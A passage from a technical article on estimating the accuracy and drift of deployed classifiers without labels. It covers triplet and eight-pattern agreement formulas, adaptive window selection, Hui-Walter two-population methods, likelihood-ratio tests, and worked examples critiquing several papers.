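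Researchers have not always made this assumption explicit. In Bonald and Combes's model, a worker is equally likely to be right whatever the true answer. Fu and colleagues derive the product from conditional independence and a symmetry argument. In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023), Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues cite only conditional independence, so their proof has a gap unless each labeller is equally accurate on both classes.

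*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) makes the same objection to Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's solution for independent classifiers, which amounts to the triplet formula written in error rates. Their solution sets the share of items that two classifiers both get wrong equal to the product of the classifiers' overall error rates. The correct calculation multiplies the two error rates within each class and then averages the products over the classes.

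He also objected to the square root. In a finite segment, every true accuracy is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 870 out of 1,000, but the square root of a ratio is usually irrational, so the formula will almost never give the exact accuracy. This objection is correct but minor, because an operator who wants to know whether accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.7 does not need an exact fraction. The mistake about classes is more serious because a longer segment does not reduce it.

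### Solving for each class separately

Corrada-Emmanuel's own method drops the assumption of equal class accuracies by using all eight vote-pattern counts instead of three agreement rates. The seven unknowns are the three sensitivities, the three specificities and the share of positive items. The eight counts must add up to the size of the segment, so only seven are independent, which is just enough for the seven unknowns.

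Under conditional independence, each pattern's share is a sum of two products. The share of items with pattern 110, for instance, is

s × sens₁ × sens₂ × (1 − sens₃) + (1 − s) × (1 − spec₁) × (1 − spec₂) × spec₃

Corrada-Emmanuel used computer algebra to eliminate the unknowns one by one until only a quadratic equation in s remained. He proved that the full system has exactly two solutions, one of which gives the true values if the errors in the segment are exactly independent.

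Here is an invented segment of 1,000 items:

| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 88 | 72 | 36 | 16 | 144 | 64 | 60 | 520 |

The calculation runs as follows.

1. Find the share of items that each classifier labels positive: f₁ = 0.34, f₂ = 0.24 and f₃ = 0.20.
2. For each pair, take the share that both label positive and subtract the product of their separate shares. Classifiers 1 and 2 both label 160 items positive, so Δ₁₂ = 0.16 − 0.34 × 0.24 = 0.0784. The other two pairs both give 0.056.
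3. Do the same for all three together: T = f₁₂₃ − f₁f₂f₃ − f₁Δ₂₃ − f₂Δ₁₃ − f₃Δ₁₂. Here f₁₂₃ = 0.088, and T = 0.02352.
4. Calculate the share of positive items: s = ½ × (1 − T / √(4Δ₁₂Δ₁₃Δ₂₃ + T²)). The square root is 0.0392, so s = ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.
5. For classifier 1, calculate g₁ = √(Δ₁₂Δ₁₃ / (Δ₂₃ × s(1 − s))) = 0.7. This is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The sensitivity is f₁ + (1 − s)g₁ = 0.9, and the specificity is 1 − f₁ + s × g₁ = 0.8.

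The same steps give a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for classifier 2, and 0.6 and 0.9 for classifier 3. Step 5 is the triplet formula with covariances in place of the C values.

The other solution reverses the true classes, so 80% of the items are positive and classifier 1 has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1. The operator needs other information to choose between the two solutions. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests either a rough idea of the class mix or confidence that the classifiers are better than chance. His example is US tax records, where people who earn more than $50,000 a year are the smaller class and should remain so.

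A simpler method treats the majority label as the truth and scores each classifier against it. For the same segment, this overestimates the sensitivity and specificity of both classifier 1 (0.92 and 0.82) and classifier 3 (0.66 and 0.92), because each classifier's own vote helps determine the majority label. Majority voting also always produces plausible estimates, however badly its assumptions fail.

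For monitoring, the main advantage of the eight-pattern solution is that it estimates the class mix separately. An operator who sees overall accuracy fall from 0.80 to 0.74 can check whether the classifier's sensitivity or specificity changed, or only the share of positive items. However, T depends on three-way patterns, some of which may be rare, and the method still assumes that the classifiers are independent within each class.

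### Impossible answers

Both calculations can return results that make no sense, and an operator should treat these as warnings.

If errors are independent and each classifier is equally accurate on both classes, then C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃ is a square, so it can't be negative. If the three agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.46, the C values are 0.48, 0.32 and −0.08, and the formula takes the square root of −1.92. No accuracies could produce these rates under the assumptions. The quantity under the square root in the eight-pattern solution can also be negative, which makes the results complex.

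Other results are real numbers outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if classifier 1 agrees with each of the other two on 90% of items, and they agree with each other on 80%, the triplet formula gives classifier 1 an accuracy of about 1.016. At these rates, classifiers 2 and 3 never both disagree with classifier 1 on the same item. If classifier 1 were perfect and the other two each made independent errors on 10% of items, both would disagree with it on about 1% of items.

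In a short segment, chance alone can push an estimated accuracy above 1, especially for a nearly perfect classifier, so an impossible estimate doesn't always mean that the classifiers' errors are linked. The assumptions can also fail when the estimates are possible. For example, three copies of a classifier with an accuracy of 0.7 always agree, so the triplet formula gives each of them an accuracy of 1. Shared errors like these are the more dangerous failure for a monitoring system, because they make the classifiers look more accurate than they are without triggering a warning.

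Corrada-Emmanuel tested the warnings on three data sets: US income records, descriptions of mushrooms, and an artificial set called twonorm. To keep errors as independent as possible, he trained each classifier on its own 200 items, using three features that the others did not use. He tried 300 ways of dividing up the features, trained and tested each ten times, and varied the number of test items. Trios that gave sensible answers were easier to find on the income records and twonorm than on the mushrooms. Twonorm worked best, perhaps because its features were generated independently.

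After he discarded suspicious trios, the best remaining estimates were within about 1% of the truth. This is encouraging for an operator who can choose from many trios, but he also found that even slight correlations between errors were hard to handle. He showed algebraically that the resulting error in the estimates grows as the sum of a classifier's sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the level of random guessing. A weak third classifier is therefore a poor choice even when its errors are only slightly correlated with the others'.

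Some programs discard these warnings. The algorithms of Bonald and Combes, Fu and colleagues, and Mazzetto and colleagues all take the absolute value before the square root, so they never return a complex number. In their experiments, Mazzetto and colleagues also forced every estimated accuracy into the range from 0.1 to 0.9. This makes sense for their purpose of combining votes into labels, but an operator monitoring accuracy should record the raw values first.

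### How far back to look

So far the segments have had a fixed length. If they are too short, the agreement rates vary mostly by chance, but segments that are too long mix items from before and after a change, which makes the accuracy estimates lag behind the change.

Two earlier methods chose the window length from an assumption about the speed of drift. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) estimates error rates from running averages of agreement and includes a version for labellers whose accuracy changes. According to Mazzetto and colleagues, this version assumes that no accuracy moves by more than a known amount from one item to the next. Fu and colleagues instead assumed a known limit on the difference between consecutive distributions of the data. An operator rarely knows either number. Guessing too high makes the windows short and noisy,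 while guessing too low fills them with outdated items. If the speed of drift changes, any fixed guess will also be wrong some of the time.

Mazzetto and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require this guess. For each new item, it chooses a window of the most recent 1, 2, 4, 8 or more items. With n classifiers, it works as follows.

1. Take the classifiers' votes, a list of m window sizes, a permitted failure probability δ and a sensitivity setting β.
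2. Calculate A = √(2 ln[(2m − 1) × n(n − 1) / δ]), which allows for the number of comparisons that the algorithm might make. With three classifiers, m = 20 and δ = 0.1, A is about 3.94.
3. Start with the smallest window.
4. Continue as long as there is a larger window to try and enough past data to fill it.
5. Calculate every C for the current window of r items and for the next one of 2r items. If no C moves by more than A × (2β/√r + √(1/(2r))), accept the larger window and go back to step 4.
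6. Otherwise, stop and keep the smaller window.
7. Use the C values from the chosen window.
8. Apply the triplet formula to each classifier in turn, using the pair of others whose C is furthest from zero. If that C is exactly zero, return an accuracy of 0.5.

The comparison in step 5 is the core of the method. If nothing has changed, C for the last 1,024 items and C for the last 2,048 should differ only by chance. With β = 0.1, the permitted difference at this step is

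3.94 × (0.2/32 + √(1/2,048)) ≈ 0.112

The larger window contains the smaller one, so its C is the average of the newer half and the older half. A movement of 0.112 in this average means that the two halves differ by about 0.223 in C, which is 0.112 in agreement rate. The algorithm therefore stops growing the window when some pair's agreement differs by about 11 percentage points between the latest 1,024 items and the 1,024 before them. The limit shrinks as the windows get longer:

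| Growing the window from | to | Difference in agreement that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 89 points |
| 64 | 128 | 45 points |
| 256 | 512 | 22 points |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 11 points |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 5.6 points |
| 16,384 | 32,768 | 2.8 points |

For windows below 16 items, the limit is above 100 points, so the algorithm never stops there. When classifier 1 fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in the example, its agreement with classifier 2 dropped by 12 points, so the algorithm would need roughly 1,000 items from after the fall to cut off the old data fairly reliably. If classifier 1 had fallen only to 0.85, agreement would have dropped by 3 points, and the algorithm would need about 16,000 items. Until it cut off the old data, the estimate would lie between the old accuracy and the new one. This delay is partly deliberate, because a small change does little damage to the estimate, and discarding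 data to avoid that damage would add more noise than it removed.

Mazzetto and colleagues make this trade-off precise by splitting the error in C into two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for a window of r items is at most

√(2 ln[n(n − 1)/δ] / r) + 12 × (the sum, over the steps in the window, of the largest change in any classifier's accuracy)

The first part is *statistical error*, which falls as the window grows. With three classifiers and δ = 0.1, it is 0.089 for 1,024 items and 0.063 for 2,048. The second part is *drift error*, which stays the same or grows as the window extends further back. Nobody can measure drift error directly, because only one item arrives at each moment, so the algorithm compares windows instead. If two windows differ by more than chance would explain, some drift must have occurred. If they don't, the larger window is probably safe to use.

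They prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would achieve, but the constant is too large for the bound to serve as a margin of error. With the settings from their experiments and a weakest classifier of accuracy 0.6, the bound on the error in an estimated accuracy is above 1 even for the longest window. The theorem gives good reason to expect the algorithm to adapt sensibly, but an operator would have to measure its precision by experiment.

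### Tests on changing data

The clearest test used 20,000 artificial items and three labellers. At any time, two labellers had an accuracy of 0.9 and the third had an accuracy of 0.6. A different labeller became the weak one after 5,000 items, and again after 15,000. In results averaged over ten runs, the algorithm shortened its window after each change, and its estimates moved close to the new accuracies. The estimates were worse just after a change, before enough new items had arrived. Smaller errors appeared in the middle of the stable periods, when a newly enlarged window briefly included some items from before the last change.

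The step-5 rule explains the delay. Each change moved the agreement of two pairs from 0.58 to 0.82 or the reverse, and detecting a change of that size takes about 256 new items. However, the changes were large and sudden, and the data satisfied every assumption. The experiment shows that the algorithm chooses windows well when the triplet formula is correct, but it cannot show how often that is the case.

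Mazzetto and colleagues also used real video from a tennis broadcast. Six labelling rules voted on whether each of 17,970 frames belonged to a rally. Some rules could abstain, and the team replaced each abstention with a random vote. They ran the test once on the original video and once with extra drift, which they created by shuffling the rules' names with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each frame. They combined the votes, giving more weight to rules with higher estimated accuracy, and compared the combined labels with the true ones.

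No fixed window did best throughout the shuffled video, but the adaptive algorithm performed about as well as whichever window was best at the time. It chose shorter windows when the names were shuffled. On the original video, long fixed windows also did well, probably because a few of the rules were accurate throughout. Most of the drift in this test was therefore artificial. The shuffling also changed every labeller's accuracy at once, which is easier to notice than a gradual decline in one of them.

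In a test on 20,000 animal photographs, six detectors of features such as spots or the colour orange helped to separate horses and sheep from giraffes and bobcats. The mix of animals changed after every 4,000 images.

| Window | Accuracy of the combined labels |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 62.5% |
| 1,024 images | 62.3% |
| 256 images | 60.8% |
| Simple majority vote | 60.6% |
| 4,096 images | 59.3% |
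| All past images | 55.5% |

The adaptive window did no better than a fixed window of 1,024, given the fixed window's standard error of 0.4 points. Its advantage is that an operator without labels could not have known to choose 1,024. Using all past images gave estimates so outdated that ignoring the detectors' accuracies altogether worked better.

Only the artificial experiment compared each labeller's estimated accuracy with its known accuracy. The video and photograph tests evaluated only the combined labels. A weighted vote can be right even when the weights are rough, so these tests support the method more for labelling data than for monitoring classifiers.

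The algorithm also has two weaknesses that matter more for monitoring than for labelling. It assumes that every classifier stays better than chance, and its last step can't return an accuracy below 0.5. If a classifier's accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the algorithm would report 0.7. An operator can catch this by checking the signs of the C values, as Bonald and Combes do.

The triplet formula's other weakness is that it can't detect concept change. Concept change doesn't alter the votes of fixed classifiers, so the formula keeps returning the old accuracies. Mazzetto and colleagues write that their analysis also covers concept change, with suitably adjusted assumptions. But those assumptions still require independent errors, and three classifiers that all learned the old labels will now be wrong about the same items.

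## Using time segments in place of a third classifier

With only two classifiers, one segment doesn't supply enough information to calculate their accuracy. Their votes on an item can form four patterns (++, +−, −+ and −−, with classifier 1's label first). The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so only three are free, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of positive items. A second segment adds three more free shares. If each classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across segments, the second segment adds only one unknown, its own share of positive items, so the two segments together give six equations in six unknowns.

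Hui and Walter devised this method for medicine in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). They wanted to evaluate a new test against a standard test that also makes mistakes. Treating the standard as perfect would count some of its errors against the new test. Hui and Walter proposed giving both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. An operator can use two periods as the populations, such as a month in which half the emails are spam and a month in which a fifth are.

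The method assumes that the class mix differs between the segments, that each classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across them, and that the classifiers' errors are independent given the true class. Hui and Walter thought this independence was reasonable for tests based on unrelated measurements, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

### The equations and an example

If a share s of a segment is positive, the expected shares of the four patterns are

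- ++ : s × sens₁ × sens₂ + (1 − s) × (1 − spec₁) × (1 − spec₂)
- +− : s × sens₁ × (1 − sens₂) + (1 − s) × (1 − spec₁) × spec₂
- −+ : s × (1 − sens₁) × sens₂ + (1 − s) × spec₁ × (1 − spec₂)
- −− : s × (1 − sens₁) × (1 − sens₂) + (1 − s) × spec₁ × spec₂

Suppose classifier 1 has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and classifier 2 has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Half of the items in segment A and a fifth of those in segment B are positive.

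| Segment | ++ | +− | −+ | −− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

An operator who sees only this table can recover all six unknowns. The following steps rearrange Hui and Walter's closed-form solution.

1. Find the share of items that each classifier labels positive. For classifier 1 it is 0.55 in A and 0.34 in B, and for classifier 2 it is 0.45 and 0.24. Both shares drop by 0.21. Multiply the two drops: P = 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0441.
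2. In each segment, take the share of ++ and subtract the product of the two classifiers' positive shares. This gives Δ_A = 0.37 − 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.1225 and Δ_B = 0.16 − 0.34 × 0.24 = 0.0784.
3. Calculate the difference between the segments' true positive shares: d = 1 / √(1 + 2(Δ_A + Δ_B)/P + ((Δ_A − Δ_B)/P)²) = 0.3.
4. Calculate their sum: 1 − d × (Δ_A − Δ_B)/P = 0.7. The positive shares are therefore 0.5 and 0.2.
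5. Divide each classifier's drop from step 1 by d. For classifier 1 this gives 0.21/0.3 = 0.7, which is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Its sensitivity is 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.9, and its specificity is 1 − 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. Classifier 2 works the same way.

Taking the negative square root in step 3 gives a second solution with the classes swapped. Hui and Walter ruled out this solution by requiring the standard test to be better than chance.

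They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern US and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but they are weak evidence for the method because the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study and the comparison did not cover false positives. Mantoux and Tine are also both skin tests, which makes them a poor example of tests with unrelated bases.

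### What happens when accuracy drifts

An operator who wants to detect drift has a more basic problem, because the method assumes there isn't any. Suppose that classifier 1's sensitivity falls from 0.9 in segment A to 0.7 in segment B, and nothing else about the classifiers changes. The shares in B become 0.128, 0.172, 0.112 and 0.588. The same five steps now give these results:

| | True value in A | True value in B | Method's answer |
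|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of classifier 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 in both |
| Specificity of classifier 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 in both |
| Sensitivity of classifier 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 in both |
| Specificity of classifier 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 in both |
| Positive share | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 in A, 0.13 in B |

These answers reproduce all eight pattern shares exactly. The operator would conclude that classifier 1 had excellent, constant sensitivity, when it had started to miss 30% of the positives. Only classifier 2, which did not change, looks worse than it was.

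When only classifier 1's sensitivity differs between the segments, the algebra reduces to

estimated sens₁ = [s_A(1 − s_B) × sens₁ in A − s_B(1 − s_A) × sens₁ in B] / (s_A − s_B)

In the example this is 4/3 × 0.9 − 1/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.97. The weights add up to 1, but one is negative, so the estimate always lies outside the range between the two true values. The further the sensitivity falls in B, the higher the estimate. If it had fallen to 0.6, the estimate would have been exactly 1, and only a larger fall would have alerted the operator by producing an impossible estimate above 1.

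If the fall happens instead in the segment with more positives, the estimate is 4/3 × 0.7 − 1/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.63, which is too low. The method also gives classifier 2 an impossible specificity of 1.03, so the operator would at least know something was wrong.

Epidemiologists have found the same behaviour in simulations. In *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem* (2009), Branscum, Johnson and colleagues gave one test a different sensitivity in each population, then fitted a model that assumed the two sensitivities were equal. When neither test had perfect specificity, the estimated sensitivity was either above both true values or below both, and the estimates of prevalence and of the other test's specificity were also wrong.

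When one test was perfectly specific, the estimate was close to a weighted average of the two true values. This is because if classifier 2 never flags a negative item, everything it flags is positive, so the share of those items that classifier 1 also flags directly measures classifier 1's sensitivity. An operator with such a classifier could calculate this share for each segment to see the drift. Few classifiers are that specific, but a rule that flags only exact copies of known spam might come close. The operator would still have to assume that classifier 1 does as well on those copies as on other spam.

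### Choosing segments with different class mixes

The method also needs the class mix to differ between segments. If two segments have the same mix, the second repeats the first and adds no equation. In simulations, Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, showed that the size of the difference in prevalence affects the precision of the estimates. Even when the difference is large, the method needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a simulation for a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, found that 50,000 samples from two dissimilar populations would determine a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points.

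*Chapter 14 Sensitivity analyses*, from an online course on these models, cites a review that found only one harm from near-equal positive shares. The fitting procedure can fail to converge, which the analyst would notice. That may be the only harm when accuracy is constant, but if accuracy drifts, near-equal shares also magnify the resulting error, because the formula above divides by s_A − s_B. With positive shares of 0.5 and 0.4, the same fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.7 gives an estimate of 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.3.

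When the share of positives differs greatly between segments, the estimate mostly reflects the segment with more positives. With shares of 0.5 and 0.05, the estimate is 0.91, close to the true value in segment A. Toft and colleagues likewise found that unequal sensitivities pull the estimate towards the population where the disease is more common. If an operator compares a spam-heavy reference month with a recent month that had little spam, the estimate will therefore mostly reflect the reference month.

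The operator therefore has to choose between neighbouring days, which probably have similar accuracy but also similar class mixes, and segments with very different mixes. Those segments are often months apart, or one of them contains something unusual, such as a large spam campaign, which may be easier or harder to detect than ordinary spam. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare populations in different places. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, describes equal test performance across populations as difficult to achieve. Where brucellosis is more common, other infections that trigger the same test may also be more common, which would raise the rate of false positives.

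### Testing whether accuracy stayed constant

More segments make it possible to check the assumption. Each new segment adds three free proportions for two classifiers, or seven for three, but only one unknown if accuracy is constant. Once there are more equations than unknowns, there may be no solution that fits the data, which would be evidence against the assumption.

| Segments | Spare equations, two classifiers | Spare equations, three classifiers |
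|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (two short) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 |
| S | 2S − 4 | 6S − 6 |

*Chapter 7 Multiple populations*, from the same course, calls the model with two tests and two populations "barely identifiable", because it has as many parameters as the data have degrees of freedom.

A *likelihood-ratio test* puts the spare equations to use. The operator finds the constant accuracies and the positive shares that best fit all the segments together, calculates the pattern counts they predict, and compares these with the observed counts:

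G = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / predicted)

The sum runs over every pattern in every segment. If accuracy is constant and the other assumptions hold, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are spare equations. For two classifiers and three segments, the test rejects the assumptions at the 5% level when G exceeds 5.99. For three classifiers and two segments, the threshold is 12.59.

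For example, suppose classifier 1's sensitivity stays at 0.9 in segments A and B, then falls to 0.7 in a third segment, C, where 35% of items are positive. In C, classifier 1 labels 37.5% of items positive and classifier 2 labels 34.5% positive. If the accuracies estimated from A and B still held, the share of positive items in C would be 25% based on classifier 1's labels but 35% based on classifier 2's, so the two estimates conflict. With 1,000 items in each segment, G would be roughly 20, well above the threshold.

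The test does not identify which classifier changed, however. The pattern shares in C fit two explanations exactly:

- 35% of items are positive, and classifier 1's sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.7.
- 25% of items are positive, and classifier 2's specificity fell from 0.9 to 0.81.

An operator with two classifiers needs outside information, such as a rough idea of the class mix or a few labels, to choose between the possible explanations. In a much larger example, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the error rates of its AI-text detectors shift over time but anchors them with labelled benchmarks and web pages from before 2022. A third classifier would also be enough if errors are independent, because the operator can then solve each segment separately with the eight-pattern method. Comparing the solutions shows which classifier's sensitivity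 or specificity changed.

### What the test can miss, and what else can set it off

With two classifiers, the test checks whether the segments' pattern shares, plotted as points, lie on a straight line. They must if accuracy is constant, because every segment then mixes the same two distributions of votes, one for positive items and one for negative items, in different proportions. Two segments can't reveal drift because any two points lie on a line, so the test needs at least three.

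Some kinds of drift keep the points on a line. Suppose classifier 1's sensitivity is 0.9 when half of the items are positive, 0.84 when 35% are and 0.7 when 20% are. The pattern shares in the middle segment are then almost exactly halfway between those of the other two, so the test doesn't detect the drift and the method again returns a constant sensitivity of 0.97. Sensitivity could fall like this if positives became harder to recognise as they became rarer. Such a close fit to a line would take some coincidence, but drift that leaves the points near a line would also be hard to detect.

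The test can miss shared errors in the same way. If two classifiers make linked errors at the same rate in every segment, the pattern of votes for each class is still the same in all of them, so the points still lie on a line. The estimated accuracies will be wrong, but adding segments won't reveal the problem. Toft and colleagues similarly warn that adding tests or populations cannot in general make up for dropping the assumption of independence. In simulations, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025, *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*) also found that models assuming independence did badly under most kinds of dependence.

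The test can also reject when no classifier has changed. Possible causes include:

- *Shared errors that vary between segments.* With three classifiers, even a constant link between errors can lead to rejection, because the errors it causes in the estimates depend on the class mix.
- *A different mix of easy and hard items.* If a clinic starts to see milder cases, a classifier's sensitivity falls although the classifier treats each kind of case as before. This is real performance drift, but retraining may not be the right response.
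- *Items that belong to neither class*, like the rabbits sent to a program that separates cats from dogs.
- *Repeated items.* The test treats every item as a separate draw. If one spam campaign sends 200 nearly identical emails, the classifiers will vote the same way on all of them, and the counts will vary far more than the test expects.
- *Rare patterns.* The chi-squared distribution is a poor guide when some patterns hardly ever occur.

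For rare patterns, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues recommend a parametric bootstrap in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (2016). The analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, fits the model to each, and checks how often their G values exceed the observed one. The paper's main finding was that, at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, tests of fit often missed dependence between errors that was large enough to matter. Deployed classifiers usually process far more items than a diagnostic study has patients, so operators should have more power. But with millions of items, the test will also reject the model for departures too small to matter, so the operator should look at how much the estimates moved as well as at G.

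After a rejection, the operator can look for the segment responsible. The course's chapter on sensitivity analyses suggests leaving out one population at a time to see whether the estimates change, or giving one population its own sensitivity and specificity for one of the tests. With two classifiers, giving one of them separate values in one segment uses up two spare equations, so three segments are enough to fit this model, but a fourth is needed to test it.

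### Unlabelled streams

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies Hui and Walter's method to machine learning, using groups of items as the populations instead of time segments. If the data come from several places, such as separate data centres, the paper suggests treating each place as a population. Otherwise, it suggests splitting a single stream with *latent profile analysis*, a statistical method that sorts items into groups with similar features.

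Slote and Lee's first test used 569 breast tumours from the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data set. Latent profile analysis divided the tumours into two populations by measurements such as radius and texture. They then trained a random forest and a support vector classifier on 200 tumours, giving each classifier different measurements to make their errors more independent, and used the other 369 for the estimates. The second test used Adult, a set of US census records from 1994 where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The two populations were women and men, and a logistic regression and a random forest, again with different features, labelled 6,513 test records.

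To estimate the unknowns they used *Gibbs sampling*, which works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for every sensitivity, specificity and positive share.
2. Given these values, draw at random how many of the items with each vote pattern are truly positive.
3. Treat those numbers as known, and draw new values for the sensitivities, specificities and positive shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread gives an interval.

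The results were much better for the tumours than for the census records. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity, and the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity.

| Data | Classifier | False-positive rate: estimate (true) | False-negative rate: estimate (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.044 (0.031) | 0.310 (0.211) |
| Breast cancer | Support vector | 0.101 (0.132) | 0.453 (0.451) |
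| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.008 (0.058) | 0.392 (0.554) |
| Adult | Random forest | 0.010 (0.094) | 0.207 (0.477) |

For the tumours, the 95% intervals contained all four true error rates, though some were wide, such as 0.20 to 0.43 for the random forest's false-negative rate. The estimated shares of cancers were further off, at 0.82 and 0.04 against true shares of 0.64 and 0.12. On Adult, the method underestimated the false-positive rates by a factor of 7 to 10, and none of the four intervals contained the true error rate. The estimates implied that the classifiers were about 90% and 94% accurate, when they were 82% and 81% accurate. Slote and Lee state that the intervals contained the true values for both data sets, but this is inconsistent with their own figures for Adult.

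The published counts also show that sensitivity was not constant across the two groups of tumours. About 22 of the 180 patients in the second group had cancer, but the random forest called only 10 of the 180 malignant, so its sensitivity there was at most 45%. Its overall sensitivity was 79%, so it must have found at least 85% of the cancers in the first group. Splitting the data by tumour measurements is likely to cause such a difference, because cancers that look benign tend to be grouped with the benign tumours. An operator with only one population should therefore be wary of creating a second one this way.

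On Adult, the random forest's false-positive rate must also have been somewhat higher for men (at least 10%) than for women (at most about 8%). Shared errors probably distorted the estimates more than this difference did. All four estimated error rates were too low, as happens when two classifiers make the same mistakes and the method counts their agreement as accuracy. Even classifiers trained on different census columns can both mistake a well-educated but modestly paid person for a high earner. Slote and Lee suggest checking independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but this isn't possible with two classifiers and two populations, because there are only as many equations as unknowns.

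The online version replaces Gibbs sampling with the closed-form solution, which is faster but gives no intervals. When each item arrives, both classifiers label it. The program then reruns the latent profile analysis on the whole history and updates the counts and estimates. These reruns often moved items to different groups. In the breast-cancer stream, the estimates were so unstable at first that Slote and Lee left out the first 250 steps, although the data set has only 569 items.

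The estimates were imprecise even for the last 200 steps. The support vector classifier's actual false-positive rate was 0.18, and the estimates were off by 0.10 on average. Estimates of the random forest's false-negative rate were off by 0.09 on average, which is as large as the rate itself. The estimates also ranked the classifiers in the wrong order. The estimated balanced accuracy was 0.96 for the random forest and 0.73 for the support vector classifier, whereas the true error rates imply 0.84 and 0.88.

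Slote and Lee considered this a clear improvement on the Rand index, a measure of how well two groupings of the same items match. But they calculated the index from the true labels, so an operator without labels can't use it. For a binary classifier, the index is also little more than accuracy on another scale. An accuracy of 0.90, for example, gives an index of about 0.82.

Hui and Walter's paper is the better source for the closed-form solution, because the version that Slote and Lee printed reverses a sign in the formula for the false-negative rate. For classifier 1 in the example above, their version gives −0.9 instead of 0.1.

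None of their experiments included a fall in accuracy, and the online version is poorly suited to detecting one. It never discards old counts, so after a year of stable operation, a week of bad decisions would barely change the totals. An operator could fix this by keeping separate counts for each week or month and applying the likelihood-ratio test to them, ideally with a third classifier.

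## The view that disagreement can only prove a contradiction

Hui and Walter's method can fit the vote counts perfectly and still give the wrong accuracies, because many combinations of accuracy, class mix and shared errors produce the same counts. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) avoids this problem by not estimating accuracy. His earlier eight-pattern solution needed independent errors, but here he assumes nothing about errors. He argues that without labels, an operator can safely conclude only what holds for every possible answer key, or list of correct labels. If two classifiers disagree on even one item, they can't both be perfect, but complete agreement rules out nothing, since both could be entirely right or entirely wrong.

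### Counting errors

Each disagreement between two binary classifiers means one error, so if they disagree on 42 of 100 items, they have made at least 42 errors between them, and one of them has made at least 21. Agreement of 58% therefore proves that the two classifiers can't both be more than 79% accurate. In general,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ D

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and D is the share of items on which the classifiers disagree. The accuracy of the worse classifier is at most 1 − D/2.

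This bound comes from the earlier identity e₁ + e₂ = D + 2B by dropping the shared errors B, which the operator can't see. It is exact if the classifiers share no errors, and gets looser as they share more. If the classifiers agree on 58% of items, both could be 79% accurate, but both could also be 21% accurate if they were wrong about every item they agreed on.

With more than two classes, both classifiers can be wrong about an item they disagree on, but at least one must be, so the bound still holds. The same inequality implies that no classifier can score highly against two grading schemes that often disagree. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) uses this to check its results for classifiers that grade eye photographs under different published schemes.

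### Trying every class mix

High overall accuracy can hide failure on a rare class, so Corrada-Emmanuel usually sets a requirement for each class separately, such as more than 50% of the spam and more than 50% of the legitimate mail. The operator doesn't know how many items belong to each class, so the alarm tries every possibility:

1. Count how often each classifier gives each label.
2. Assume a class mix, such as 3 spam emails and 7 legitimate ones.
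3. List the numbers of correct labels that each classifier could have in each class. Its right and wrong labels must add up both to its own totals and to the assumed class sizes.
4. Check whether all the classifiers could meet the requirement in every class.
5. Repeat for every other class mix, and raise an alarm only if none of them passes.

The constraints in step 3 are strict. Suppose a classifier labels 4 of 10 emails as spam and 6 as legitimate. Between 0 and 4 of its spam labels can be correct, and between 0 and 6 of its legitimate labels. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possible results across all class mixes, compared with 286 before the operator counts the labels.

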